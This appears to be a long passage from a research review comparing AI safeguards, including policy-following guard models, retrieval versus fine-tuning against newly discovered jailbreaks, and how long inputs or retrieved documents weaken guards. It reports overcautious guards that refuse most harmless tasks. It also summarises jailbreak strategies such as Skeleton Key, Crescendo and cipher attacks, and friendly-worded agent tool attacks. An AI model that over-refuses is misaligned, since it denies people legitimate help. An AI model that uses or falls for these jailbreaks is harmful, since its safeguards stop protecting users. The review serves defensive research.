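They trained the guard on 40,000 of these conversations and 40,000 items from existing safety datasets. A third of the items included written reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 items. The finished guard can generate reasoning before its verdict or give the verdict immediately.

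The test set has 543 conversations. Each policy typically has ten rules, and the rules do not appear in training. DynaGuard's largest version, with 8 billion weights, had an F1 of 73.1 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1, and Qwen3-8B, the general model the researchers trained to make DynaGuard, scored 60.7. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, although the researchers put the policy into its prompt as a custom category. As in the finance test, a general model handled unfamiliar rules far better than a guard trained on a fixed set of harms.

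Another experiment, on the smaller Qwen3-4B, separated the effects of the two kinds of training data. It used WildGuard to test ordinary safety judgements and DynaBench to test judgements under unseen policies.

| Training data | WildGuard F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, twice as many items | 74.5 | 71.8 |

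Training on safety data barely improved the guard's score on unseen policies, while training on varied policies more than doubled it. The varied policies also raised the score on ordinary safety judgements by 27 points, even though they contain none of the usual harm categories. This is good evidence that training can teach the general skill of applying rules. But a guard trained on both kinds of data did slightly worse on each test than one trained only on the data matching that test.

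Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard on rules they had not written, using IFEval, a standard test of whether models follow instructions on matters such as length and format. DynaGuard checked the responses of another model, Ministral-8B. When it found a violation, it explained the problem and Ministral tried again. This raised Ministral's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other guards produced no improvement.

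### Turning a policy into a question

*Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard from the French AI company Mistral that has 3 billion weights and can apply a new policy without retraining. Developers write the policy as a yes-or-no question. A bank might ask, "Does this message seek help getting a gambling payment past a bank's block?" Shieldstral's score is the probability of the token "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The guard flags anything above 0.5 unless the developer chooses another cut-off.

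Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained the guard in *Shieldstral* on about 54 million items. Most came from public datasets with different labels and categories, which the researchers converted into questions. They also paired the same text with different questions. For example, a message that plans to set fire to a house while people sleep gets "yes" for a question about physical violence and "no" for one about another category of harm, so a guard that only detects unsafe text would get one of them wrong. For a further 4.4 million items, a language model rewrote harmless text to break one rule but not a closely related one.

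The researchers tested each stage on policies grouped and worded differently from those in training. Before safety training, the model never answered "yes". Training on public data gave an F1 of 61.1%, but the guard still missed more than half of the violations. The rewritten text raised F1 to 84.4%. Violations made up about 62% of this set, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored about 77%, higher than the guard trained on public data alone.

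Calvi and colleagues made the final guard as a weighted merge of three models: one trained on all the data, one trained only on the public data, and an ordinary instruction-following model. On a separate test of unfamiliar policies, the merged guard achieved an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large and reasons before it answers. Both guards scored 84.9% across ordinary text safety tests.

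"Unfamiliar" has a narrower meaning here than in DynaBench. Ten of the 12 broad subjects in Shieldstral's test roughly matched subjects in its training, so the test mostly measures whether the guard can apply new definitions to familiar kinds of harm. A rule about discounts or card blocks would differ more from that training, and Calvi and colleagues did not test Shieldstral on DynaBench. Shieldstral's test is also simpler, because the guard answers one question at a time instead of applying a policy of ten rules.

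Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the guide published with the model, recommends a separate query for each policy. To identify which rule a message broke, a bank with 15 rules would run the guard 15 times on every message. If it only needed an overall verdict, it could list the subjects in the instruction and ask one broad question.

### OpenAI's policy reader and its limits

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. It uses an approach OpenAI developed for its internal tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool to reason from a policy to a judgement about a piece of content, rewarding it when its label matched an expert's. OpenAI says it can now change its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

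OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the guard receives several policies at once and must label the content correctly under every one. The larger version did so 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. The general models they were built from scored about 32%. GPT-5, a much more capable general model, scored 43.2% when it reasoned first, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

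These figures understate the guard's accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. A guard that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. But errors would also combine this way in a bank with many rules. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used or whether the guard had seen them in training, so the Wikipedia test and Mistral's test are better evidence that gpt-oss-safeguard can follow unfamiliar policies.

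OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for complex risks where accuracy matters most. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that guards trained on chemical weapons beat a larger model that they had only prompted. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, when a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when the developer has too few examples to train one. The gambling problem meets at least two of these conditions on the first day.

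A narrow rule may need fewer examples than OpenAI's figure suggests, as Sangfor's updates showed, although those tests did not include gpt-oss-safeguard.

### How much reasoning helps

Sreedhar and colleagues tested whether a guard follows new policies better when it reasons first. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one safety dataset with and without reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On tests with custom policies, reasoning raised average F1 from 0.845 to 0.878.

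Almost all the improvement came on CoSA, one of the two tests, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. CoSA's policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal case. On the other test, which covers subjects such as financial and tax advice, F1 rose only from 0.871 to 0.876. Hoover and colleagues also found little benefit on DynaBench, where DynaGuard scored 73.1 with reasoning and 72.5 without. Reasoning may therefore help most when a policy allows something that the guard learned to block.

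Short reasoning was less useful for applying a written policy. A guard trained to write one sentence of reasoning did as well as one with full reasoning on ordinary safety tests, but scored only 0.837 on CoSA. Long reasoning slows each call, so a developer might reserve it for unusual policies. Sreedhar and colleagues trained another guard that can switch reasoning on or off.

More varied training data also helped. When the researchers added conversations with instructions about which topics an assistant may discuss, a reasoning guard's CoSA score rose from 0.862 to 0.909. This agrees with the DynaGuard results, since learning to apply a rule about staying on topic also trains a guard to read its instructions.

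### Rules that need outside facts

Checking some rules requires information that appears in neither the policy nor the conversation. For example, the bank might require its assistant to recommend only gambling helplines that exist. A guard that reads only the policy and the conversation can't reliably check whether a phone number is real.

*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes this problem in work at Mozilla.ai on advice for refugees and asylum seekers. The team wrote policies based on mistakes that native speakers had found in models' answers, such as unsafe referrals. Guards without outside information often approved claims they could not verify. They also gave different scores when the same policy was in English and in Farsi.

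The team then built a guard that can search the web. At a conference in June 2026, 35 participants compared it with a version that could not search, and the two gave the same verdict 90% of the time. Searching sometimes improved the verdict. In one case, the guard found a factual error that the other version had missed, and changed its verdict from "pass" to "borderline".

The 90% figure is little evidence of whether search makes a guard more accurate, because two guards can agree and both be wrong. The figure also depends on which model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on every run, making about four tool calls per run. GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2 calls per run, so on most of its runs participants were comparing two guards that had not searched.

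## Which method better stops a newly discovered attack

Suppose staff at the bank notice a new jailbreak on Monday and save five examples of it. They could store the examples for retrieval, rewrite a prompt to address them, or train a model on them. Any of these could help, but it is hard to tell which would stop the most attacks on Tuesday, because researchers rarely give two methods the same examples.

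Two studies reached opposite conclusions. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, found that fine-tuning a guard worked better than showing it examples. Halloran found that retrieving examples usually worked better than training the answering model on them.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires both methods to learn from the same examples. Class-RAG beat a fine-tuned Llama by a wide margin on outside data, but the comparison was uneven because only Class-RAG had the new examples.

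Both methods should also start from the same model, since a better model may recognize an attack without any new examples. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a guard that looks up stored cases with three fine-tuned guards. They aimed for guards of similar size, but the lookup guard ran on Qwen3-8B, while Llama Guard 3, for example, is built on a Llama model. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the underlying models.

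The methods should be compared when they refuse the same share of harmless requests. Choi and colleagues also tested safeguards for AI agents. TrustAgent let through 4.0% of attacks written with PAIR, while Membrane let through 44.3%. But TrustAgent refused 85.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 7.4% for Membrane.

Researchers can fairly compare guards that produce a score by adjusting each cut-off until the false refusal rates match. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) compared jailbreak detectors at a false refusal rate of 1%. PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, and one they kept retraining missed 0.2%.

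Finally, the test should include versions of the attack that neither method has seen, because attackers modify attacks that stop working. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but far fewer when they were written using unfamiliar jailbreaks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test that left one type of jailbreak at a time out of a classifier's training. The classifier was less likely to detect the missing type if its strategy was more distinctive, which suggests that new questions using a known type of jailbreak are an easier test than a new type.

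### Turning one example into a thousand

According to Peng and colleagues, no defence has yet made a model completely resistant to attack. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole class of each one after seeing a few examples. To test this, they made two versions of each of six jailbreaks and let the defences learn from only one version of each.

| Jailbreak | Version the defences learned from | Unseen variant |
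|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A model keeps rewriting the request | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a Python script or a table | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning instead of a refusal | Also tells the model to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
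| Crescendo | Moves a conversation gradually towards a harmful subject | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or number codes | Uses Morse code |

The training set and the two test sets had no harmful requests in common, so a defence had to recognize the jailbreak and could not rely on having seen the request before.

A handful of examples is very little to train on, so the researchers generated more, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. They showed Llama-3.1-70B a successful jailbreak and asked it to summarize the strategy, then apply it to a different harmful request. They did this 1,000 times for each jailbreak. For example, one Skeleton Key request about hiding a casino payment could add requests about forged documents or stolen cards to the bank.

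Some of the copies were poor. In one case, Llama was supposed to write a Skeleton Key request for bomb instructions, but it wrote a request for instructions to build a household device that warns the community of an emergency. The training sets held about 1,000 attacks per jailbreak, which suggests that Peng and colleagues kept the poor copies. A guard trained on them could start blocking harmless questions.

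The researchers gave the examples and copies to five defences:

- For pattern rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a text pattern to match each attack. The system blocks any request that matches one of the patterns.
- The embedding classifier is a simple statistical model that learns to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless requests.
- The guard shown examples is Llama Guard 2, which reads the five most similar stored attacks before it judges a request.
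- The fine-tuned guard is also Llama Guard 2, trained on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests.
- For the defence prompt, Claude writes a short reminder to counter each attack. It revises the reminder if the attack still works or if the model refuses a harmless request. The system later adds the reminder for the most similar stored attack to the user's request.

The defence prompt is an adaptive prompt for the answering model, while the other four defences screen requests before they reach the answering model. Peng and colleagues tested all five with GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B as the answering models.

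### Why the fine-tuned guard won

After seeing one example of each jailbreak, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the version it had learned from and 93.6% on unseen variants. With those reductions, an attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% as an unseen variant.

Pattern rules also did well on the original versions, with more than a 15-fold reduction after one example, but they and the embedding classifier were much weaker on the variants. The guard shown examples lost less of its protection when the attack changed, and the defence prompt sometimes did better on the variants than on the originals. More examples generally helped, but the fine-tuned guard remained the best on both the originals and the variants.

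The fine-tuned guard, however, needed the generated copies. When it trained on one real example of each jailbreak, repeated many times, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both versions. With 1,000 attempts at copying each example, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The defence prompt did better than the fine-tuned guard when neither had copies, but it barely improved as copies were added. If the bank cannot generate good copies, it may get better protection from rewriting a prompt than from training a guard.

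Writing the copies with the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the success rate of attacks against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the improvement was uneven across the models in between. The other defences gained little from better copies.

The fairest comparison of retrieval and training in this study is between the two versions of Llama Guard 2, which started with the same weights, drew on the same attacks, and were tested on unseen variants. But the version with retrieval was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained to use retrieved examples and it retrieved only attacks. Class-RAG's classifier was trained to use its examples and always received safe ones as well.

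Safe examples can make a large difference. Membrane learns from pairs of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. When Choi and colleagues removed this step, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3%, and the attack success rate rose from 9.1% to 12.3%. A better lookup guard might therefore have come closer to the fine-tuned one.

The defences in *Rapid Response* also had unequal false refusal rates. Peng and colleagues adjusted only the fine-tuned guard's cut-off, aiming to keep its refusals at their original level. The guard had the smallest increase in refusals and the fewest successful attacks. Making the other defences equally lenient would probably have let more attacks through and widened the guard's lead.

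But the refusal test favoured the fine-tuned guard. The harmless requests used to train and test it both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly explain the low refusal rate. They also used a version of WildChat filtered to remove inappropriate content. Few of those requests would look as suspicious as the betting-shop customer's, so it is unclear whether the guard would block her.

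### What followed Rapid Response

Piet and colleagues later tested retraining over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, kept in date order. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own judgements cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false refusal rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on human labels.

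Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because most jailbreaks changed slowly. But if the detector labels a completely new attack harmless, it then trains on that wrong label. To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues added a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the question in the prompt, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor found some attacks that the retrained detector had missed, including the odd strings of characters that GCG produces.

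Sangfor's production system handles new subjects as well as new disguises. Ming and colleagues compared it with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when requests look unusual. False claims about territory did not look unusual, so AdaptiveGuard never trained on them. Its F1 score was 18.8 out of 100, compared with 99.1 for Sangfor's system.

AdaptiveGuard detected four of the six threats. For those four, Ming and colleagues gave it all the examples their own system had generated. It scored between 86 and 94, while Sangfor's guard scored between 96 and 98 after its final update. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to AdaptiveGuard's use of LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. Training on the same new examples can therefore produce noticeably different protection.

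*GuardrailAgent* describes a lookup guard that adds the attacks it misses to its knowledge bases. The guard's average detection rate reached 80% after 90 attack prompts.

Choi and colleagues' results suggest that Membrane, a guard that stores past attacks, generalizes fairly well to variants. Ming and colleagues argue that such guards generalize weakly and cite Membrane as an example, but they did not test one. Each of Membrane's stored cases describes an attack's strategy, when to block a request that uses it, and when to allow one that only looks similar. When a request arrives, a language model discards retrieved cases that do not apply, and the guard decides using the rest.

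Choi and colleagues filled the store with cases from five jailbreaks, using 28 harmful requests and 28 harmless counterparts, and tested it on a sixth. They then let Membrane learn from the sixth jailbreak as the requests arrived. The table shows the results when Membrane protected an ordinary chat model.

| Withheld jailbreak | Attack success with no guard | With cases from the other five | After learning from the new one | False refusals, before and after learning |
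|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 91.9% | 17.2% | 16.4% | 5.0% → 5.1% |
| PAP | 87.2% | 46.6% | 27.0% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| TAP | 93.8% | 15.9% | 8.0% | 2.8% → 4.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 76.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% → 3.6% |
| FlipAttack (scrambles the text) | 81.3% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 5.0% → 4.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (keeps finding new strategies) | 88.4% | 32.8% | 20.7% | 2.5% → 3.8% |

Membrane stopped most attempts in every row even before it learned from the new jailbreak. The researchers wrote the harmless test requests to resemble the harmful ones, so the low false refusal rates are more reassuring than similar rates on ordinary conversations would be. Without examples, Membrane had the most trouble stopping PAP, which tries to persuade the model, and adding examples barely improved its defense against PAIR.

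The researchers supplied a harmless counterpart for each new harmful request in this test, but a bank would have to write its own or have a model write them. The three fine-tuned guards in the main comparison were also not trained on Membrane's cases. Choi and colleagues compared Membrane with a guard continually fine-tuned on the same interactions, but they report that comparison in an appendix and give none of its figures in the main text.

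### Retrieving replies to follow and replies to avoid

Halloran tested retrieval and training on the answering model itself. The models act as agents through the model context protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to software tools. The attacks are friendly requests without the alarming words that usually trigger a refusal. In one, the user asks for a quick look at some system logs because they might contain hints about login details.

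Halloran built these attacks from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o turned each vulnerability into a series of commands, checked whether an agent with ten file-handling tools could carry them out, and wrote a friendly request for the result. Halloran kept 115 of the resulting 1,150 attacks for testing and added the other 1,035 to the training data, along with 1,035 harmless requests.

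Each training request has a preferred reply and a rejected one. For an attack, the preferred reply is a refusal, and the rejected one makes the tool calls that carry out the attack. For a harmless request, the preferred reply makes the correct tool call, and the rejected one makes an opposite call, such as writing to a file when the user wants to read it.

Halloran's method, RAG-Pref, uses these pairs without training:

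1. An embedding model turns the user's request into an embedding.
2. The software retrieves the preferred replies closest to the request.
3. It retrieves the same number of rejected replies in the same way.
4. It adds both sets to the system prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred replies and avoid the rejected ones.
5. The model answers.

Halloran compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO) and SafeDPO, training the models on the same pairs. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused, averaged over ten tries per attack.

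| Model | No change | DPO | SafeDPO | Retrieval | DPO and retrieval | SafeDPO and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 28% | 58% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 64% | 68% | 64% |

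Training alone never raised a model's refusal rate above 47%, while retrieval alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 35% to 95%. Combining the two gave the best result on four of the five models. The exception was DeepSeek's 8B model, which refused 59% of attacks with retrieval whether or not Halloran had trained it.

Llama-3.2-1B gained more from training than from retrieval, but SafeDPO and retrieval together raised it to 88%. Retrieval used the same pairs as training, so it added no new information. Halloran suggests that the retrieved replies help a model recall what it learned in training.

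*MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), an earlier version of this study, tested eight models and counted the attacks each one refused on all ten tries. By this stricter measure, DPO alone beat retrieval alone on four of the eight, all of them small models with one to three billion weights. Retrieval's advantage may therefore depend on whether the model is large enough to use the examples well. Size cannot be the only factor, because Gemma-2-2B is also small, and by the same measure it refused more than twice as many attacks with retrieval as with DPO.

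Retrieval also looks less secure under the stricter measure. Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval refused only 73.4% of the attacks on every one of ten tries, so about a quarter of them worked at least once. That is a serious weakness in an agent, because a single successful attempt could give an attacker access to someone's computer.

### What the information theorem shows

Halloran uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to argue for including rejected replies. A model's choice between refusing and complying has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely, and 0.47 bits if it refuses 90% of the time.

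Let X be the request, Y the model's reply, W the retrieved preferred replies and L the retrieved rejected ones. The information that the rejected replies add is the amount by which knowing L reduces uncertainty about Y:

information added = H(Y | X, W) − H(Y | X, W, L)

Here, H is the average entropy of Y given the items after the vertical bar. Knowing more cannot increase this average, so the information added is never negative. Halloran argues that it is greater than zero if the preferred and rejected replies come from different distributions and the rejected ones affect what the model writes. The second assumption already contains much of the conclusion, since it is that the rejected replies change the output.

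The theorem does not show that the change makes the model safer. Suppose a search could return either of two sets of rejected replies, with equal probability. With one set the model refuses an attack 90% of the time, and with the other it refuses 10% of the time. Before the set is known, the chance of a refusal is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. Once it is known, the entropy is 0.47 bits for either set, so the rejected replies add 0.53 bits of information. Yet the average refusal rate is still 50%, and one of the sets makes the attack very likely to work.

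The theorem also assumes that the retrieved replies L are random even when the request X is known. With a fixed store and an ordinary nearest-neighbour search, the same request always returns the same replies. L then adds no information beyond X in the formal sense, even if the retrieved text has a large effect on the model. The theorem therefore describes an average over stores or searches that could have returned different replies.

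Halloran also estimated that the rejected replies accounted for only 0.07% to 0.68% of the measured effect of retrieval on two general chat tests. The preferred and rejected replies in those tests were similar, so the share could be larger for attacks.

The refusal experiments are better evidence that showing a model what to avoid helps. In the 2025 version, the preferred examples were harmless tool requests and the rejected ones were attacks. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B refused 23.8% of test attacks on all ten tries. That share rose to 73.4% when the model retrieved both harmless requests and attacks to avoid, but Halloran's figures imply that it fell to about 2% when the model retrieved only harmless requests. Examples of harmless tool requests seem to have encouraged the model to carry out harmful ones too.

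### The missing test of harmless tool requests

Halloran gave retrieval and training the same examples and starting models, but did not establish that the two methods had equal false refusal rates. The 2026 paper reports no refusal rate for harmless tool requests, and a model that refused every tool request would have scored 100% in its main table. Retrieval improved scores on the two general chat tests, but those tests do not measure whether an agent will still open a file when its owner asks.

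The 2025 version did include 171 harmless tool requests, and the models accepted nearly all of them under every method. But Halloran chose the software that identifies refusals partly because it counted all the replies to those same requests as acceptances, which made a near-perfect result likely. There was good reason to look for better software, since other refusal detectors had mistaken helpful replies for refusals.

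The harmless requests may also have been too easy. Claude wrote them as examples of useful tasks for people in various jobs, and Halloran checked them by hand. A harder test would include requests from an administrator with a good reason to search the same logs an attacker wants to see.

The study also lacks a clear test of unseen variants. Its 115 test attacks were new to the models, but they came from the same catalogue, tools and writing process as the training attacks. The defences had 1,035 attacks to learn from, far more than the bank would have on the first day. The results are therefore good evidence that retrieval makes some models refuse this kind of attack more often, but weaker evidence about how well it works against a newly discovered attack.

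### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is that the researchers trained different parts of the system. Peng and colleagues trained a guard, which only has to make one decision, and they could adjust its cut-off afterwards. Halloran trained the answering model, which has to write a whole reply. DPO also limits how far that model can move from its original behaviour.

Halloran's training may have adjusted the models too little. Both studies trained a small set of added weights, but Peng and colleagues used a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, 200 times as high as in Halloran's 2025 version. The right rate depends on the training method, so this does not prove that Halloran's was too low. Training one model for longer did not help much, and none of the alternative loss formulas that Halloran tried on another model worked better. But Halloran does not report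 trying other learning rates or training the models simply to copy refusals.

Retrieval was also more likely to work in Halloran's study because the answering models received examples of what to do and what to avoid, with an instruction that explained the difference. The guard in *Rapid Response* received only examples of attacks.

The attacks differed as well. A jailbreak such as Skeleton Key uses the same strategy across many subjects, so a guard can learn to recognize it from a thousand examples. Halloran's attacks have no common way of disguising a request, and the harm comes from what the tools would do. Retrieved tool calls from similar attacks might help a model recognize that a friendly-sounding request would lead to harm.

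However, training can work against requests in ordinary wording. Sangfor's gambling requests were also undisguised, and its retrained guard caught nearly all of them. Halloran's training therefore seems more likely to have done poorly because of what it trained, or how, than because the requests sounded harmless.

### An experiment that could settle it

A researcher could test one general-purpose model both as a guard and as an answering model. In each role, the model would face a disguised jailbreak and harmful tool requests in friendly wording. For each role and attack, the researcher would compare no change, retrieval, training, and retrieval with training, for a total of 16 tests. Retrieval and training would use the same attacks and harmless counterparts. Repeating the tests with 1, 5, 25 and 100 real examples would show whether the best method changes as the number of examples grows.

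Researchers can easily match false refusal rates for the guard by adjusting its cut-off. An answering model has no cut-off, so they would have to vary the number of retrieved examples and the strength of the training, then compare settings that refuse the same share of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A separate team could write the unseen variants so that these don't reflect the habits of whoever wrote the training examples.

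If training works better for the guard and retrieval works better for the answering model, whatever the attack, then the studies disagree because they changed different parts of the system. If retrieval works better in both parts against friendly tool requests, the type of attack more likely explains the disagreement. If a higher learning rate or simple training on refusals lets training match retrieval in the answering model, then Halloran's result reflects one way of training more than training in general.

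## How each method fails in ordinary use

A safeguard can fail even when nobody is attacking it. The bank's customers paste in long emails, write in several languages and ask harmless questions that mention gambling. Its staff give the assistant product leaflets to read, and they fine-tune it to write better letters. Any of these can weaken a safeguard that did well in testing.

### Bad matches and missing rules

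A similarity search returns the closest items in the store even when none is relevant, which lowered the scores of Class-RAG and ADRAG on some datasets. A developer can spot this problem by saving the retrieved items with each decision and reading those saved with wrong decisions.

A guard that retrieves policy passages can also miss a relevant one. Suppose one paragraph of the bank's policy forbids advice on getting around the gambling block, and another lets the assistant explain how long the block takes to switch off. If the search returns only the first paragraph, the guard may reject a harmless question about timing even though it correctly applied the text it received. The bank could store each rule with its exceptions, or put the whole policy in the prompt if the policy is short enough.

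### Long inputs and short examples

Stored examples can also match a request poorly because of their length. kNNGuard compares the activations a request produces with those of 100 stored examples, which are normally short. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Niccolò Ronchetti tested it on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens, using two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B.

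The guard had to recognize harmful content and, in a separate task, read a passage, a question and an answer and decide whether the passage supported the answer. The table gives the AUROC of kNNGuard's activation score, which is the chance that the score ranks a random bad item above a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and model | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
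|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, Qwen | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Harmful content, Gemma | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Unsupported answers, Qwen | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Unsupported answers, Gemma | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

Ronchetti gives two reasons for the fall in this score. First, activations change with the length of the text as well as its content, so a long request lies far from all the short examples, and its nearest neighbours are a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Second, kNNGuard uses only the activations for the last token, and one harmful sentence among thousands of words may barely affect them.

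The change in activations is unlikely to explain the whole drop in performance. On the second task with Qwen, the average supported answer had a cosine similarity to the stored ones of 0.84 for short inputs, 0.18 for medium inputs and 0.26 for long inputs. kNNGuard did worse on long inputs than on medium ones, even though the similarity was higher. The stored examples for this task also came from a single source, while the test drew on six, so a change of subject may account for some of the drop.

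The complete guard's performance dropped less on harmful content because it also scores the wording of a request. Its AUROC fell only from 0.810 to 0.755 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.687 with Gemma. The wording model reads only the first 256 tokens, which was enough here because the harmful subject usually ran through the whole text. It would miss a harmful request at the end of a long forwarded email. On the second task, the passage came before the answer, so the wording model never reached the answer in long inputs.

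The fix is a second store of 100 long examples, which the software uses when a request exceeds 256 tokens. This raised the complete guard's AUROC on long harmful content from 0.721 to 0.886, averaged over the two models, without adding delay or affecting short requests. Mixing short and long examples in one store worked nearly as well on long inputs (0.876) but made the guard slightly worse on short ones.

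Ronchetti also tried reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two most suspicious readings. Together with the second store, this raised the activation score from 0.554 to 0.828. But the complete guard, which by then also used a different wording model, scored only 0.853, so the second store alone gave the best overall result.

None of the repairs helped much with long passages on the second task, where the best score was 0.607, so the bank shouldn't rely on kNNGuard to check whether an answer about mortgages agrees with a long leaflet.

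### Ordinary documents can weaken refusals

Task retrieval, such as fetching a mortgage leaflet, can make a model less safe even when the documents are harmless. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that such documents can lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

Researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without retrieved documents. For each question, a keyword search picked the five closest paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2 judged the safety of the replies and the paragraphs, and a second model also judged the paragraphs. For 94.7% of the questions, neither model found anything unsafe in the five paragraphs.

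The table shows the share of unsafe replies for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies to 9.2% of the questions, and more than four fifths of those replies came when all the documents were safe. It gave unsafe replies in all 16 risk categories with documents, compared with seven without them. Gemma-7B looks like an exception only because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs provided.

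An and colleagues read some of the unsafe replies and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful details it had learned in training, despite instructions in the prompt to use only the documents.

Models often failed to follow that instruction. When the researchers supplied random paragraphs with ordinary factual questions, Phi-3-Medium still answered 29% correctly, although the paragraphs were very unlikely to contain the answers. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it usually followed the instruction, but it still became less safe when given relevant documents.

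The instruction may have caused some of the unsafe replies, because the prompts without documents were worded differently. It probably didn't cause all of them, since models tended to become less safe with more documents. Even one document made a noticeable difference. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Documents also change a guard's verdict

Documents added to a request can also affect the judgement of a separate guard. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were prompted to act as guards. The guards judged 6,795 harmful requests and about 54,000 replies, first without documents and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs added to the request.

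On average across the five guards, the documents changed the verdict on 10.9% of requests and 8.4% of replies. On requests, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests, changing its verdict on 24% of them. About nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong, so it missed roughly 19 more of every 100 harmful requests. Of the 150 changed reply verdicts that the researchers checked by hand, 64% had become wrong.

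Adding documents after the first made little difference. Random paragraphs also changed the guards' verdicts, though for four of the five guards they changed slightly fewer verdicts on replies than relevant paragraphs did.

Documents seem to push guards towards calling a request safe. When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, about 14% of the verdicts on requests changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. So the documents reduced false refusals, but they also led guards to let more harmful requests through. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative, neutral text with safe content.

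More reasoning helped very little. With gpt-oss-120b set to reason at length, verdicts changed 0.5 percentage points less often on requests and 1.5 points less often on replies. The smaller gpt-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

She and her colleagues also told the guards to ignore any documents and judge only the request or reply. All five guards then changed their verdicts on replies less often, but only three did so on requests. For four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were for the worse. The guard still has to process the documents along with the instruction to ignore them.

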